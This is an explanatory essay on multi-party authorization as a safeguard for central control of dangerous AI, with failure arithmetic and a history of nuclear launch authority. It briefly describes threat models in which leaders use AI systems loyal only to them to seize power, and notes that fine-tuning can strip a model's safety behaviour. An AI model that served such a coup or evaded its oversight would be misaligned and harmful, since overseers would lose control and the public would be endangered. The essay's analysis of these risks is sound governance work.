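# Multi-party authorization in central control of dangerous AI, and how independent the parties are

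## Central control of AI and the arithmetic of shared authorization

Multi-party authorization is a security measure that lets a system carry out an action only after several people or institutions have approved it, or several keys have been used. Banks use it for large payments, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and cryptocurrency owners for the wallets that hold their largest sums. In AI governance, it comes up as a safeguard on central regimes, in which one company, government or international body decides who may build, hold or run the most dangerous AI systems.

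A central AI regime keeps dangerous capabilities away from almost everyone, so a great deal depends on whoever controls them. If one person, password or office can unlock those capabilities, an adversary has to compromise only one target. Multi-party authorization keeps control central but divides the power to use it among key-holders, meaning the people, institutions or states whose consent counts. The protection they give depends far more on whether a single event could make several of them fail together than on how many there are, and fairly simple arithmetic shows by how much.

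### Why some people want a single gate

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a paper on AI and computer security, lists the practical benefits of running a model only on the developer's own computers: the developer can track how people use the model, cut off access and enforce policies. These controls work only while the developer holds the only copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The paper also notes that once the weights are public, or a gated model leaks, anyone with a copy can avoid the restrictions on the developer's servers, and further training on a small dataset can undo the model's safety behaviour.

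The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He worries that some future invention will be a "black ball", a technology that by default devastates the civilization that discovers it. States lack the policing to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world cannot solve its most serious coordination problems when each state has a national interest in defecting. Bostrom argues that humanity will remain vulnerable until it fixes both weaknesses. He counts this as a reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, though other reasons might outweigh it.

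Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also locate the world's AI chips, monitor their use and restrict research. An Executive Council would govern all this, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues concede that the proposal "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they judge this risk smaller than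 the risk on the present course.

Critics doubt that judgement. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, grants for the sake of argument that well-meaning people run the surveillance, that it works and that voters agreed to it. It still objects to any system with a single point of failure, and adds that the risk of totalitarianism rises if the people in charge cannot be assumed to mean well. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a regime can be engineered to have one point of control without a single point of failure.

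### Theft, capture and abuse

A single point of control can fail through theft, capture or abuse. In a theft, an outsider such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group obtains the key, or what it protects, without the holder's consent. An institution can cancel a stolen key and issue another, but it cannot recall copied weights or apply its authorization rule to them.

In a capture, a faction takes over the office that holds a key, such as a ministry, a board or a regulator. The key stays with that office, so every signature is genuine and every procedure looks normal. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems used for surveillance and policing, including IJOP, the Chinese police platform in Xinjiang, Sfera, Moscow's facial-recognition system, and the licence-plate cameras of the American company Flock Safety. It classes IJOP and Sfera as the most centralized,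 and finds that centralized systems have fewer stakeholders who can veto or constrain them, so a captured oversight body can continue to exist while checking very little. On the same evidence, fragmentation also has drawbacks. Flock Safety, whose system is a collection of separate deployments, lacks the means to detect abuse by its users, and a decentralized network is harder to dismantle.

The lawful holder of a power can abuse it by using it for a purpose nobody authorized, without any intruder or change of regime. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how senior officials in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and use it to build up power until they can stage a coup. Forethought, which published the report, considers leaders of frontier AI projects,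 heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. It adds that AI systems could form a workforce loyal to those leaders alone. Such a workforce would remove an informal second key, because a leader who depends on human staff needs them to be willing to carry out orders.

Several of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose would divide power again. They recommend that projects share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A formal multi-party authorization rule likewise divides power over individual decisions. The thief then has to steal from several holders, the faction has to take over several offices, and the abusive leader has to persuade colleagues who can refuse.

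### The k-of-n rule and its neighbours

A k-of-n rule lets an action go ahead once any k of n key-holders consent. A 2-of-2 rule requires both to agree, while a 3-of-5 rule requires any three of the five, and the other two need not know. A lock with two keyholes can enforce the rule, as can a program that counts signatures or a mathematical method that splits one secret into shares. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) defines the rule for validators who vouch for a claim, and specifies that repeated signatures from the same identity count once. This condition is easy to break in practice, because a program that counts keys will accept two keys held by one person as if they belonged to two key-holders.

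Separation of duties is a different safeguard that assigns the steps of one task to different people, as when one employee orders goods, another confirms their arrival and a third pays the invoice. None of them can complete the task alone, which stops a lone fraudster. But each judges only one step and nobody rechecks it, so a mistake in one step can pass through the rest unnoticed. Under a k-of-n rule, by contrast, the key-holders all consent to the same action, and each can, at least in principle, examine all of it.

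Duplicating a key works against the purpose of shared authorization. A company that gives a second manager a spare key so that work can continue during holidays has created a 1-of-2 rule, under which either manager can act alone. The spare protects the company against the loss of a key, but it also doubles the number of people from whom a thief could steal one.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

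Every rule of this kind can fail in two ways. In a wrongful approval, an action goes ahead when somebody should have stopped it. In a wrongful refusal, error, absence or obstruction blocks an action that should have gone ahead. Reactor engineers count both as failures of a component. A glossary in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 guide, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, defines failure to include functioning when not required as well as not functioning when required.

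Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of gaining control of any given key-holder in a year, independently of the others. A system that requires a single key then has a 5% chance of failing that year. A 2-of-2 rule fails only if the adversary gets both keys, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, one-twentieth of the single-key risk.

Suppose instead that each key-holder is independently unavailable 5% of the time because of illness, travel, a broken connection or stubbornness. Both are available 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the 2-of-2 rule blocks legitimate action the other 9.75% of the time, almost twice as often as a single key would.

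For any k and n, with p as the probability that one key-holder falls, the probability that at least k of them fall is the sum

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n,

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose j key-holders out of n. Wrongful refusal follows the same formula with a different threshold, because an absence blocks the action only when fewer than k key-holders remain, which takes n − k + 1 absences. Put at 5% throughout, the formula gives these results:

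| Rule | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If a rule requires consent from k of n key-holders, k corruptions defeat it and n − k + 1 absences block it. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so requiring one more consent from the same set of key-holders makes wrongful approval less likely but wrongful refusal more likely. Only a larger set can raise both numbers. That explains the appeal of 3-of-5, which takes three corruptions to defeat and three absences to block, and so holds both errors to about 0.12%.

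Which error matters more depends on the action. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model's weights, so a high k makes sense there even if it causes delay. Delay is dangerous in an emergency shutdown, so it may be better to let any one key-holder stop the system, although any one of them could then also halt legitimate work repeatedly. A regime may reasonably have different rules for starting and stopping. Political bodies face the same tradeoff. Scher and colleagues let only a small number of parties modify their agreement so that it stays responsive and flexible. They accept that fewer governments can then block a bad amendment.

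### When keys fail together

All of these figures assume that the parties are independent. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* derives the same formula as an upper bound on an adversary's chance of success, provided that validators are compromised independently, nobody can forge an honest validator's signature, and honest validators never vouch for the false claim. The bound does not cover correlated errors, shared sources, or honest validators tricked into signing. The last exception is a large one, because a forged document or a tampered screen can deceive five honest key-holders as easily as one if all five look at it.

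Reliability engineers met the problem decades ago in nuclear power stations, where two or three identical pumps or valves guard against the failure of one. A common cause, such as a flood or a maintenance crew repeating the same mistake, can disable all of them at once. The standard simple treatment is the beta-factor model, which goes back to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). It was the first common-cause model used in practical risk studies, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most widely used across industries.

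The model divides each component's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that the whole group shares, and the rest, 1 − β, comes from causes peculiar to that component. When a shared cause strikes, every component in the group fails. If all n keys have to fail before an adversary gets through, the probability of defeat is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

If a tenth of the earlier 5% risk is common to all keys (β = 0.1), the shared part is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, and each key keeps an independent risk of 4.5%. A 2-of-2 rule then fails with probability 0.005 + 0.045² = 0.70%, nearly three times the figure for independent keys. A 3-of-3 rule fails with probability 0.51%. Adding more keys shrinks only the independent term, so it can't bring the risk below 0.5%.

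Rausand and Lundteigen derive a related result for safety systems that use voting. They compare a pair of sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, with a group of three in which two must agree. The independent part of the failure probability differs between the designs by a factor of three, but the common-cause part is βλτ/2 in both, where λ is the rate at which a sensor develops hidden faults and τ is the time between inspections. Changing the voting rule therefore does not affect this term, while lowering β or inspecting more often reduces it. By analogy, auditing key-holders twice as often would halve the average time during which an undetected common compromise could be exploited.

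The Commission's 1989 guide reports that common causes in nuclear plants do not always disable every redundant component, and that the beta factor model is reasonably accurate for up to about three or four components but generally overstates the danger beyond that. Plant operators have since adopted finer models, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The handbook still describes the beta factor as useful where information about common causes is scarce, and information about AI key-holders is very scarce.

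One of those finer models, the Multiple Greek Letter model, can be used to estimate how much the bias could matter. It adds a parameter γ (gamma), the probability that a cause that has already made two components fail also makes a third fail. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the probability that three keys fail together is 0.28%, compared with 0.51% under the beta-factor model. The hard floor of 0.5% therefore depends on the assumption that a shared cause always affects all the keys.

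For security, the bias may well run the other way, with accident data understating β for a system under attack. Unlike a flood or a worn bearing, a capable attacker looks for the weak point of a design, and will prefer one weakness that defeats several safeguards to a series of separate break-ins.

### The effective number of keys

A single figure makes such results easier to compare. The effective number of keys is the number of fully independent keys, all of them necessary, that would give the same protection as the keys actually in place:

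ln(joint failure probability) / ln(single failure probability).

The ratio of logarithms gives the equivalent number of independent keys. If each key fails with probability p, two independent keys fail together with probability p², and ln(p²)/ln(p) is exactly 2. When p is 0.05 and the two keys share a tenth of their risk, the ratio is ln(0.00703)/ln(0.05) = 1.66. A third key raises it to 1.76, and adding more keys cannot raise it above 1.77.

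| Rule | Wrongful approval, independent keys | Wrongful approval, one tenth of risk in common | Effective number with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 1.66 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.76 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 1.09% | 1.51 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.59% | 1.72 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% | 1.77 |

The 5-of-5 rule loses the most safety when the parties' errors share a cause. It would be thousands of times safer than 2-of-2 if the parties erred independently, but a modest common cause brings the two within a factor of one and a half of each other. Its rate of wrongful refusal stays high.

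These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured a 5% annual risk for AI key-holders or a β of 0.1, although researchers have measured how often a second checker repeats the first one's mistakes. Engineering practice offers a rough range for β. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, that gives a β of 0.30 for the worst design and 0.001 for the best. The international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out a shutdown. At a 5% risk per key, a β of 0.30 caps the effective number at 1.40, and a β of 0.01 caps it at 2.54. Two keys with a β of 0.01 fail together with probability 0.30%, which is lower than any number of keys with a β of 0.1 can achieve. A regime that can afford either a third key-holder or better separation between its existing two should usually choose the separation.

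The effective number compares the keys with a single key of the same quality, so it can fall when the keys improve. If the risk per key falls from 5% to 1% while β stays at a tenth, the floor on the failure probability drops from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the cap on the effective number also drops, from 1.77 to 1.5. The effective number measures how much the extra keys add, so it should be reported alongside the failure probability.

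Other fields use the same phrase for something else. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of language models that vote on an answer, defines an effective number of voters from the variance of the vote: N voters whose correctness has correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. The two keys in the example have a correlation of about 0.095. On the voting measure, many voters with that correlation would count as up to 10.5 independent ones, compared with 1.77 keys. The figures differ because a majority vote averages out ordinary errors, and moderate correlation does limited harm there. An authorization rule is meant to prevent the rare case in which everyone fails at once, and a small common cause accounts for nearly all of that risk.

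### What to ask of a real arrangement

The β of a real arrangement is seldom known, but anyone can look for what would raise it by checking what the key-holders share. Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to it. They list coupling factors such as the same design, hardware, software, procedures, location, and installation and maintenance staff. Most of these apply to people and institutions with little change. Key-holders may use the same model of signing device or the same supplier of security software, work for the same employer, or receive the same briefing. Shared AI may be another coupling factor. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that institutions which depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines may fail together. For example,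 five officials who consult the same AI system before they sign share a coupling factor, even though it would not appear on an organisation chart.

An override path is any route by which someone can change the rule, the list of key-holders or the software without the normal consents. The Commission's 1989 guide gives a mechanical parallel: an emergency water system with two parallel discharge lines, each with its own check valve, and one intake line with a third valve of the same type. An analyst can leave the joint failure of the two discharge valves out of further study, because whatever breaks them could also break the intake valve, and that alone stops the water. An administrator who can enrol new key-holders is like the intake valve, because compromising that one person is enough to defeat the rule. If an adversary has a 5% chance a year of doing so, a 3-of-5 rule that should fail 0.12%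 of the time fails about 5.1% of the time. Designers usually accept this higher risk of wrongful approval deliberately, because without an override path a few lost keys could lock everyone out for good.

If the rule binds engineers and clerks but not the head of the organisation, it can do a good deal to prevent theft but nothing to prevent abuse by that person. Forethought lists heads of state and leaders of AI projects among the likely plotters. Even a leader who formally needs other signatures may appoint the people who give them, and may be able to dismiss anyone who declines. In the beta-factor model, the leader's will is then a common cause affecting every key-holder, and as β approaches 1, the effective number of keys approaches one.

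## Nuclear weapons: launch crews, keys shared between states, and the president

In February 1958 the United States agreed to supply Britain with Thor, a nuclear-armed ballistic missile. Sixty Thors were stationed in eastern England until 1963. Launching one took two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American officer. The officers answered to different governments, either of which could refuse, so Thor came fairly close to the independence that simple calculations about shared authorization assume. An American launch order today also needs several officers to turn keys together, but they all act on the decision of one person, the president.

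### Thor: one key for each government

Under the agreement, reproduced in the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned the Thor missiles and Royal Air Force (RAF) crews operated them. The warheads remained in "full United States ownership, custody and control", and launching required a joint decision. Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, told Parliament that this meant a positive decision by both governments, and stressed that he did not mean military commanders. According to Hansard (1958), the record of parliamentary debates, the Labour politician George Brown objected that Britain would have much less control over Thor than over its own bombers.

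The British key started the missile's launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). On paper, then, either key could be used alone, but the British crew would launch a missile that would not explode, and the American would arm a warhead still on the ground. British orders went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command to the squadrons, while American orders went from Strategic Air Command through its 7th Air Division in Britain, so a false order in one network would have led to only one key being turned. The American detachment that kept custody of the warheads also ran its own communications, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, an American think tank.

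The first plan had a further barrier, because the Americans would have stored the warheads away from the missiles. Making Thor ready would have taken 57 hours with the warheads in a central store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours with them in stores at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the two sides decided to fit the warheads permanently. American custody then depended on one officer with a key. A memorandum to Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, pointed out that if holding a firing key amounted to exclusive custody, the British could claim exclusive custody too.

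The arrangement protected Britain better than it protected the United States. Only one American serviceman took part in a launch, and Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that he could have overridden a whole British crew. They think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed its own missiles in a crisis. In 1960 an RAF launch control officer armed a Thor by mistake when he leaned on the American keyway, though Sandys had assured Parliament that the warheads would stay unarmed and that nobody could launch the weapon by accident. The US Air Force and the manufacturer corrected the fault in every missile. Another launch officer remembered looking for ways round the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently to find such faults. The two governments consented independently, but the switches that registered their consent were on shared equipment, and for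 a time one man could operate both.

The keys were also needed only for the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness by telephone, apparently without consulting the Americans. American officers at the sites would have noticed, but he did not need their consent. That same week Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had warned NATO's commander that mobilisation had sometimes caused war.

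### American bombs on allied aircraft

In December 1957 NATO extended the dual key to other allies. The United States would keep nuclear warheads in Europe and hand them to allied forces in wartime. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how the alliance planned to decide on nuclear use, describes two vetoes in this arrangement: the United States could decline to release a warhead, and the European government could forbid its forces to use it. The second veto was less secure because European units took orders from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general, and some officials feared that a unit might fire on his order before its own government had agreed. Italy at first had a dual key only for its Jupiter missiles. It pressed for the same right over every nuclear weapon on its soil, and the United States eventually agreed.

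Extending such rights to the whole alliance proved much harder, since it would have given fifteen members a veto. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that five members should decide in wartime by majority vote, which is a 3-of-5 rule. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain, which owned them, and the history dismisses the scheme as scarcely credible. A k-of-n rule treats its key-holders as interchangeable, which a government that owns the weapons won't accept. West Germany wanted a say over weapons that might explode on its territory, but it expected slow consultation to bring more destruction and thought that giving several countries a veto would weaken deterrence. NATO had settled in 1962 for guidelines that promised consultation where circumstances allowed but left the procedure vague.

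Britain returned to the question in 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive. Ministers considered a dual key but rejected it because asking for one would imply that they had lost confidence in Washington, and because Italy would then want one too. They kept an informal check, in that the missiles were meant to leave their bases before firing, which would require the host government's cooperation. However, crews could technically have fired them from inside the bases.

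Custody of the aircraft bombs had a more basic weakness. Late in 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied fighters on alert with American bombs already attached. In one case, the only guard against an unauthorized take-off was an American sentry with a rifle. The committee reported to President Kennedy early in 1961 that this custody was inadequate, and in June 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in the alliance.

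Engineers call these locks permissive action links. Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, describes them as electromechanical locks deep inside the weapon that prevent its use without a code. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish authority, the legal right to order a nuclear strike, from ability, the physical means to carry one out. Presidents had claimed the authority since 1945, but without locks the ability belonged to whoever had the bomb. The new locks moved part of that ability up the American chain of command to the people who held the codes, so a pilot who overpowered the sentry could not have set off the weapon.

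The locks strengthened the American veto but not the European one, which still depended on European pilots and crews declining to fly. The locks also did not require more people to agree, since they check a code and not how many people approved it. Centralization can also cause wrongful refusals, because an enemy who destroys the headquarters before it sends the codes disarms every weapon that needs them. Commanders sometimes resisted the technology for this reason. Thor missiles never had such locks, and American missile submarines kept some technical ability to launch without outside codes until 1997.

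### From the president's decision to the launch

The president's personal control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the military. Harry Truman did not issue the order to bomb Hiroshima, though he could have stopped it. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army's chief of staff wrote that nobody was to release a third bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". The National Security Council made this formal policy in 1948, when Truman was anxious to keep the decision away from "some dashing lieutenant colonel". Knight-Boyle observes in *All the King's Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) that the justification has since reversed. Defenders of the system now argue that the president must decide alone because one person can act quickly.

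She describes how a launch would work today. If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers bring senior officials and then the president into an emergency conference. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president may choose one of the options, ask planners for a new one, or wait. The president would have less than ten minutes after the first warning to decide before the attack began to threaten the country's ability to respond.

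To give the order, the president reads a code from a plastic card, called the "biscuit", to a command centre, most likely the one in the Pentagon. The officer who checks the code confirms the president's identity but does not approve the decision, and the code does not unlock any weapon. The command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. It could do all this in about a minute.

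Launch crews receive the message within seconds. For land-based missiles, each crew consists of two officers in an underground control centre. They take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, they enter the plan, unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn their keys together. This is the best-known form of the two-person rule. A submarine launch reportedly needs the captain and three other officers.

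Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast the crew's single vote, and votes from any two of a squadron's five crews launch its 50 missiles. This is a 2-of-2 rule inside a 2-of-5 rule. Four officers could block a launch if each refused in a different crew, but six officers from three whole crews could not, because the other two crews could still supply the votes. Suppose each officer independently had a 10% chance of refusing. A crew would then fail to vote 19% of the time, but the squadron would fail to launch only about 0.6% of the time. Even if each officer were as likely to refuse as to obey, the squadron would still launch more than a third of the time.

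The same arrangement is very good at stopping a rogue officer. An unauthorized launch would need votes from two complete crews, four people in all, and unlocking codes that arrive only with the order. But neither the officers nor the voting system adds a second person's consent to the president's. Lewis and Tertrais say that the two-person rule divides the ability to act, which makes it more likely that anyone who uses a nuclear weapon has proper authority for it. A launch officer can check that an order is authentic but knows almost nothing about why the president gave it, and the military presumes that an order arriving through the proper chain is lawful. The Air Force removed Major Harold Hering after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president.

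The people in a position to object are further up the chain of command. An unprovoked order would reach senior officers at the command centre and probably the head of US Strategic Command, who must refuse an illegal order and would know whether an attack was under way. C. Robert Kehler, a general who once held that command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have stopped to ask why the president was raising the matter. With no missiles in the air, there would be time for such questions. Greg Weaver, formerly a senior planner on the Joint Staff, also thinks that a president could not simply decide one morning to start a nuclear war. He worries about "the president being erratic in a war", when the president has wide discretion and a lawyer can more easily defend a strike.

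Officials have occasionally tried to add their own check on a president's nuclear orders. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, reportedly told commanders in 1974 to clear any nuclear order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Wellerstein doubts the story and thinks such an instruction would have been unconstitutional anyway. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers in the chain of command to call him if a nuclear order came. The officers had no duty to obey either man on this point. Wellerstein (2019) asks in *NC3 Decision Making* why anyone who relies on a military veto would leave it informal. An informal veto may fail when it is needed, and it requires soldiers to overrule the civilian who commands them.

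### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave this tension its usual name, the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. Nuclear states therefore face the same tradeoff as any k-of-n rule, between wrongful refusals (failures of "always") and wrongful approvals (failures of "never"). The tradeoff is harder for them because an enemy may be trying to kill the key-holders.

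In the 1950s the United States gave priority to ensuring that its nuclear weapons could always be used when needed. It had little early warning and poor communications, so Dwight Eisenhower authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that, under this arrangement, a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders of the period also called for an automatic full response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson revised those orders in 1968. The last formal delegation of this kind appears to have ended in 1992, by which time better warning and communications had made it less necessary.

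Russia seems to require a second person's consent at the top. According to Wellerstein, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a communications case, and at least two of the three must authorize a strike. Outsiders don't know whether the president must be one of them. If any two are enough, the other two men could authorize a strike without him. If he must start the process, they can only confirm or withhold consent. In either case he appoints both of them, so their decisions may not be independent of his. Lewis and Tertrais place Russia, with France, among the countries closest to the American model, in which one person decides. Russia also has Perimetr, a system meant to get a launch order through when normal command fails. Someone must first switch it on, and a person remains involved in the launch decision.

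China's system, as analysts understand it, requires the heads of two civilian committees to act together, but the same man heads both. On the measure introduced earlier, the effective number of keys is one. Wellerstein concludes that the system therefore works just like the American one, and he argues that no state should let one person occupy two roles that exist to check each other. Israel reportedly requires its prime minister and defence minister to agree, and has another minister give the second consent when one politician holds both posts, as has often happened.

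### How independent are the launch officers?

If each missile officer had an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, a squadron would contain two fully corrupt crews about 0.006% of the time. The common cause from the earlier examples, with a probability of 0.5%, would be about 80 times more likely. These numbers are illustrative, but American launch officers do go through the same training, follow the same checklists, work for the same commanders and authenticate the same message against cards from the same source. A forged order good enough to convince one crew would probably convince all five, and it would include the unlocking codes.

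Misconduct can spread among them too. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. Investigators had found the cheating while looking into drug use. The Air Force first said that 34 officers were involved, then raised the number to 92 of the roughly 190 at the base by the end of the month. Some had shared answers by text message, and others had known about the cheating and not reported it. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, put much of the blame on commanders who treated perfect scores as a condition of promotion. In March the Air Force removed nine of the base's commanders.

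With these numbers, two Malmstrom officers picked at random had nearly a one in four chance of both being implicated. The silence of the bystanders matters more than the cheating, because the two-person rule relies on each officer being willing to stop or report the other. Officers who copy test answers to protect their careers would not necessarily help launch a missile, and any who tried would still have needed the codes. But the scandal undermines any estimate that treats the officers of one base as independent draws from a pool of reliable people. The political scientist Scott Sagan goes further, arguing that extra guards can make a site less secure.

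The designers of the warning system took more care to make its sources independent. American doctrine calls for comparing two sources that rely on different physical principles: satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars that track the missile in flight. Sunlight or a software fault that caused an error in one would be unlikely to cause the same error in the other. But the radars might not detect a missile until about ten minutes after its launch, and a president under pressure could decide before this second check was available.

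### A second consent for the president

Plenty of people would like the president to need a second consent as well. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. Between them, she and Wellerstein describe proposals going back half a century, of which these are the main types:

| Proposal | Who must agree | When | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
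| Jeremy Stone, 1975 | Majority of a committee of congressional leaders | First use | No |
| Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, 2017 | Defense secretary (the order is valid) and attorney general (it is legal) | Except under enemy attack | Yes |
| Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter | Next two in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House | Any use, unless they are out of reach | No |
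| Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, bill reintroduced in 2025 | Congress | First use | No |
| Scott Peters, bill of 2025 | Defense secretary, who certifies the order to Congress | First use | Yes |

Knight-Boyle objects to two-person control in general because a presidential appointee is unlikely to provide much of a check. The objection is sound for the defense secretary, but it hardly applies to the vice president, whom the president cannot dismiss, and it doesn't apply to the Speaker, who may well belong to the other party.

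Another objection, which applies whoever holds the second key, is that requiring it slows the decision. If missiles are on the way and the president has under ten minutes to decide, finding the Speaker could use up the remaining time. Most of the proposals therefore cover only first use, where the objection is much weaker because no incoming attack limits the time to decide. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, and William Perry, a former defense secretary, would remove the time pressure by relying on forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate later. Weaver replies that taking land-based missiles off alert would create a new danger, because in a crisis both sides would race to put them back on alert.

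An exception for enemy attack also creates a way to bypass the second consent. Somebody has to judge whether an attack is happening, and Knight-Boyle expects disputes over where first use ends and response begins. A false warning could remove the requirement for a second consent when it was most needed. Limiting the rule to first use leaves a similar gap. Wellerstein gives the example of a small hostile state that fires a single missile, which perhaps fails in mid-air. It is not obvious that the president should then be free to respond without any check.

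Deterrence is a harder problem. An enemy who knows that two people must agree might doubt that retaliation would follow, because one of them could be killed or the two could disagree. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter address the first possibility by letting authority revert to the president when the others can't be reached, which also removes much of the reason to attack them. This does not help if the others can be reached but disagree. Lewis and Tertrais looked at how all nine nuclear states decide, and found no evidence that adversaries regard collective decision-makers as less credible. This is some reassurance, but no such state has suffered a nuclear attack, and governments have strong reasons to hide their doubts. Lewis and Tertrais accept some uncertainty about retaliation in the most extreme cases, and worry more about leaving the choice to one person.

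The constitutional objection is that the president commands the armed forces, so a veto by an unelected official would be unlawful and undemocratic. Knight-Boyle thinks a rule requiring a second official's consent would probably not survive this objection. Wellerstein thinks the law is much less clear. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president transfer weapons to the military but set no procedure for using them, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. He adds that civilian control does not have to mean control by one civilian. A rule requiring two civilians to agree would satisfy it better than a system that tacitly relies on generals to disobey.

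Requiring a vote of Congress fits the Constitution's division of war powers better, but has practical problems. Wellerstein doubts that sponsors of such bills expect Congress ever to approve a nuclear first strike, so the bills would in effect ban one. He also notes that members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president. Lewis and Tertrais also oppose giving Congress a role in the decision. They suggest that Congress instead require the president, when time allows, to hear from the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before ordering a strike. None of the three would have a veto, so the consultation might change the president's mind but would not make the order depend on anyone else's consent.

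Knight-Boyle concludes, with some resignation, that sole authority may be the best available system for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Every alternative she examines has drawbacks that she thinks Congress or the executive would refuse to accept, and no president is likely to give up the power voluntarily. Her evidence supports her prediction that reform would be rejected better than it supports her conclusion that sole authority may be the best system. For a first strike in peacetime, requiring the consent of the vice president and the Speaker would take little time and would add two people whom the president cannot remove. Requiring consent would be much harder during a war, when the exceptions for enemy attack could apply, the president's legal discretion would be widest and, on Weaver's account, the existing safeguards would be weakest.

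## The internet's root key and threshold cryptography

Two launch officers have to turn their keys together only because the equipment checks for both, and anyone who can rewire it can remove the check. Cryptography can build the requirement into the key itself, so that a group with too few holders can't use the key, whatever equipment they control. The best-known public example of shared key control is the key that protects the top of the internet's naming system. Its backup relies on this kind of cryptography, but its everyday use depends on smartcards, safes and witnesses, all in buildings that one organisation runs.

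### Splitting a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*. The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. A dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, gives each holder one point on it, and destroys the original secret.

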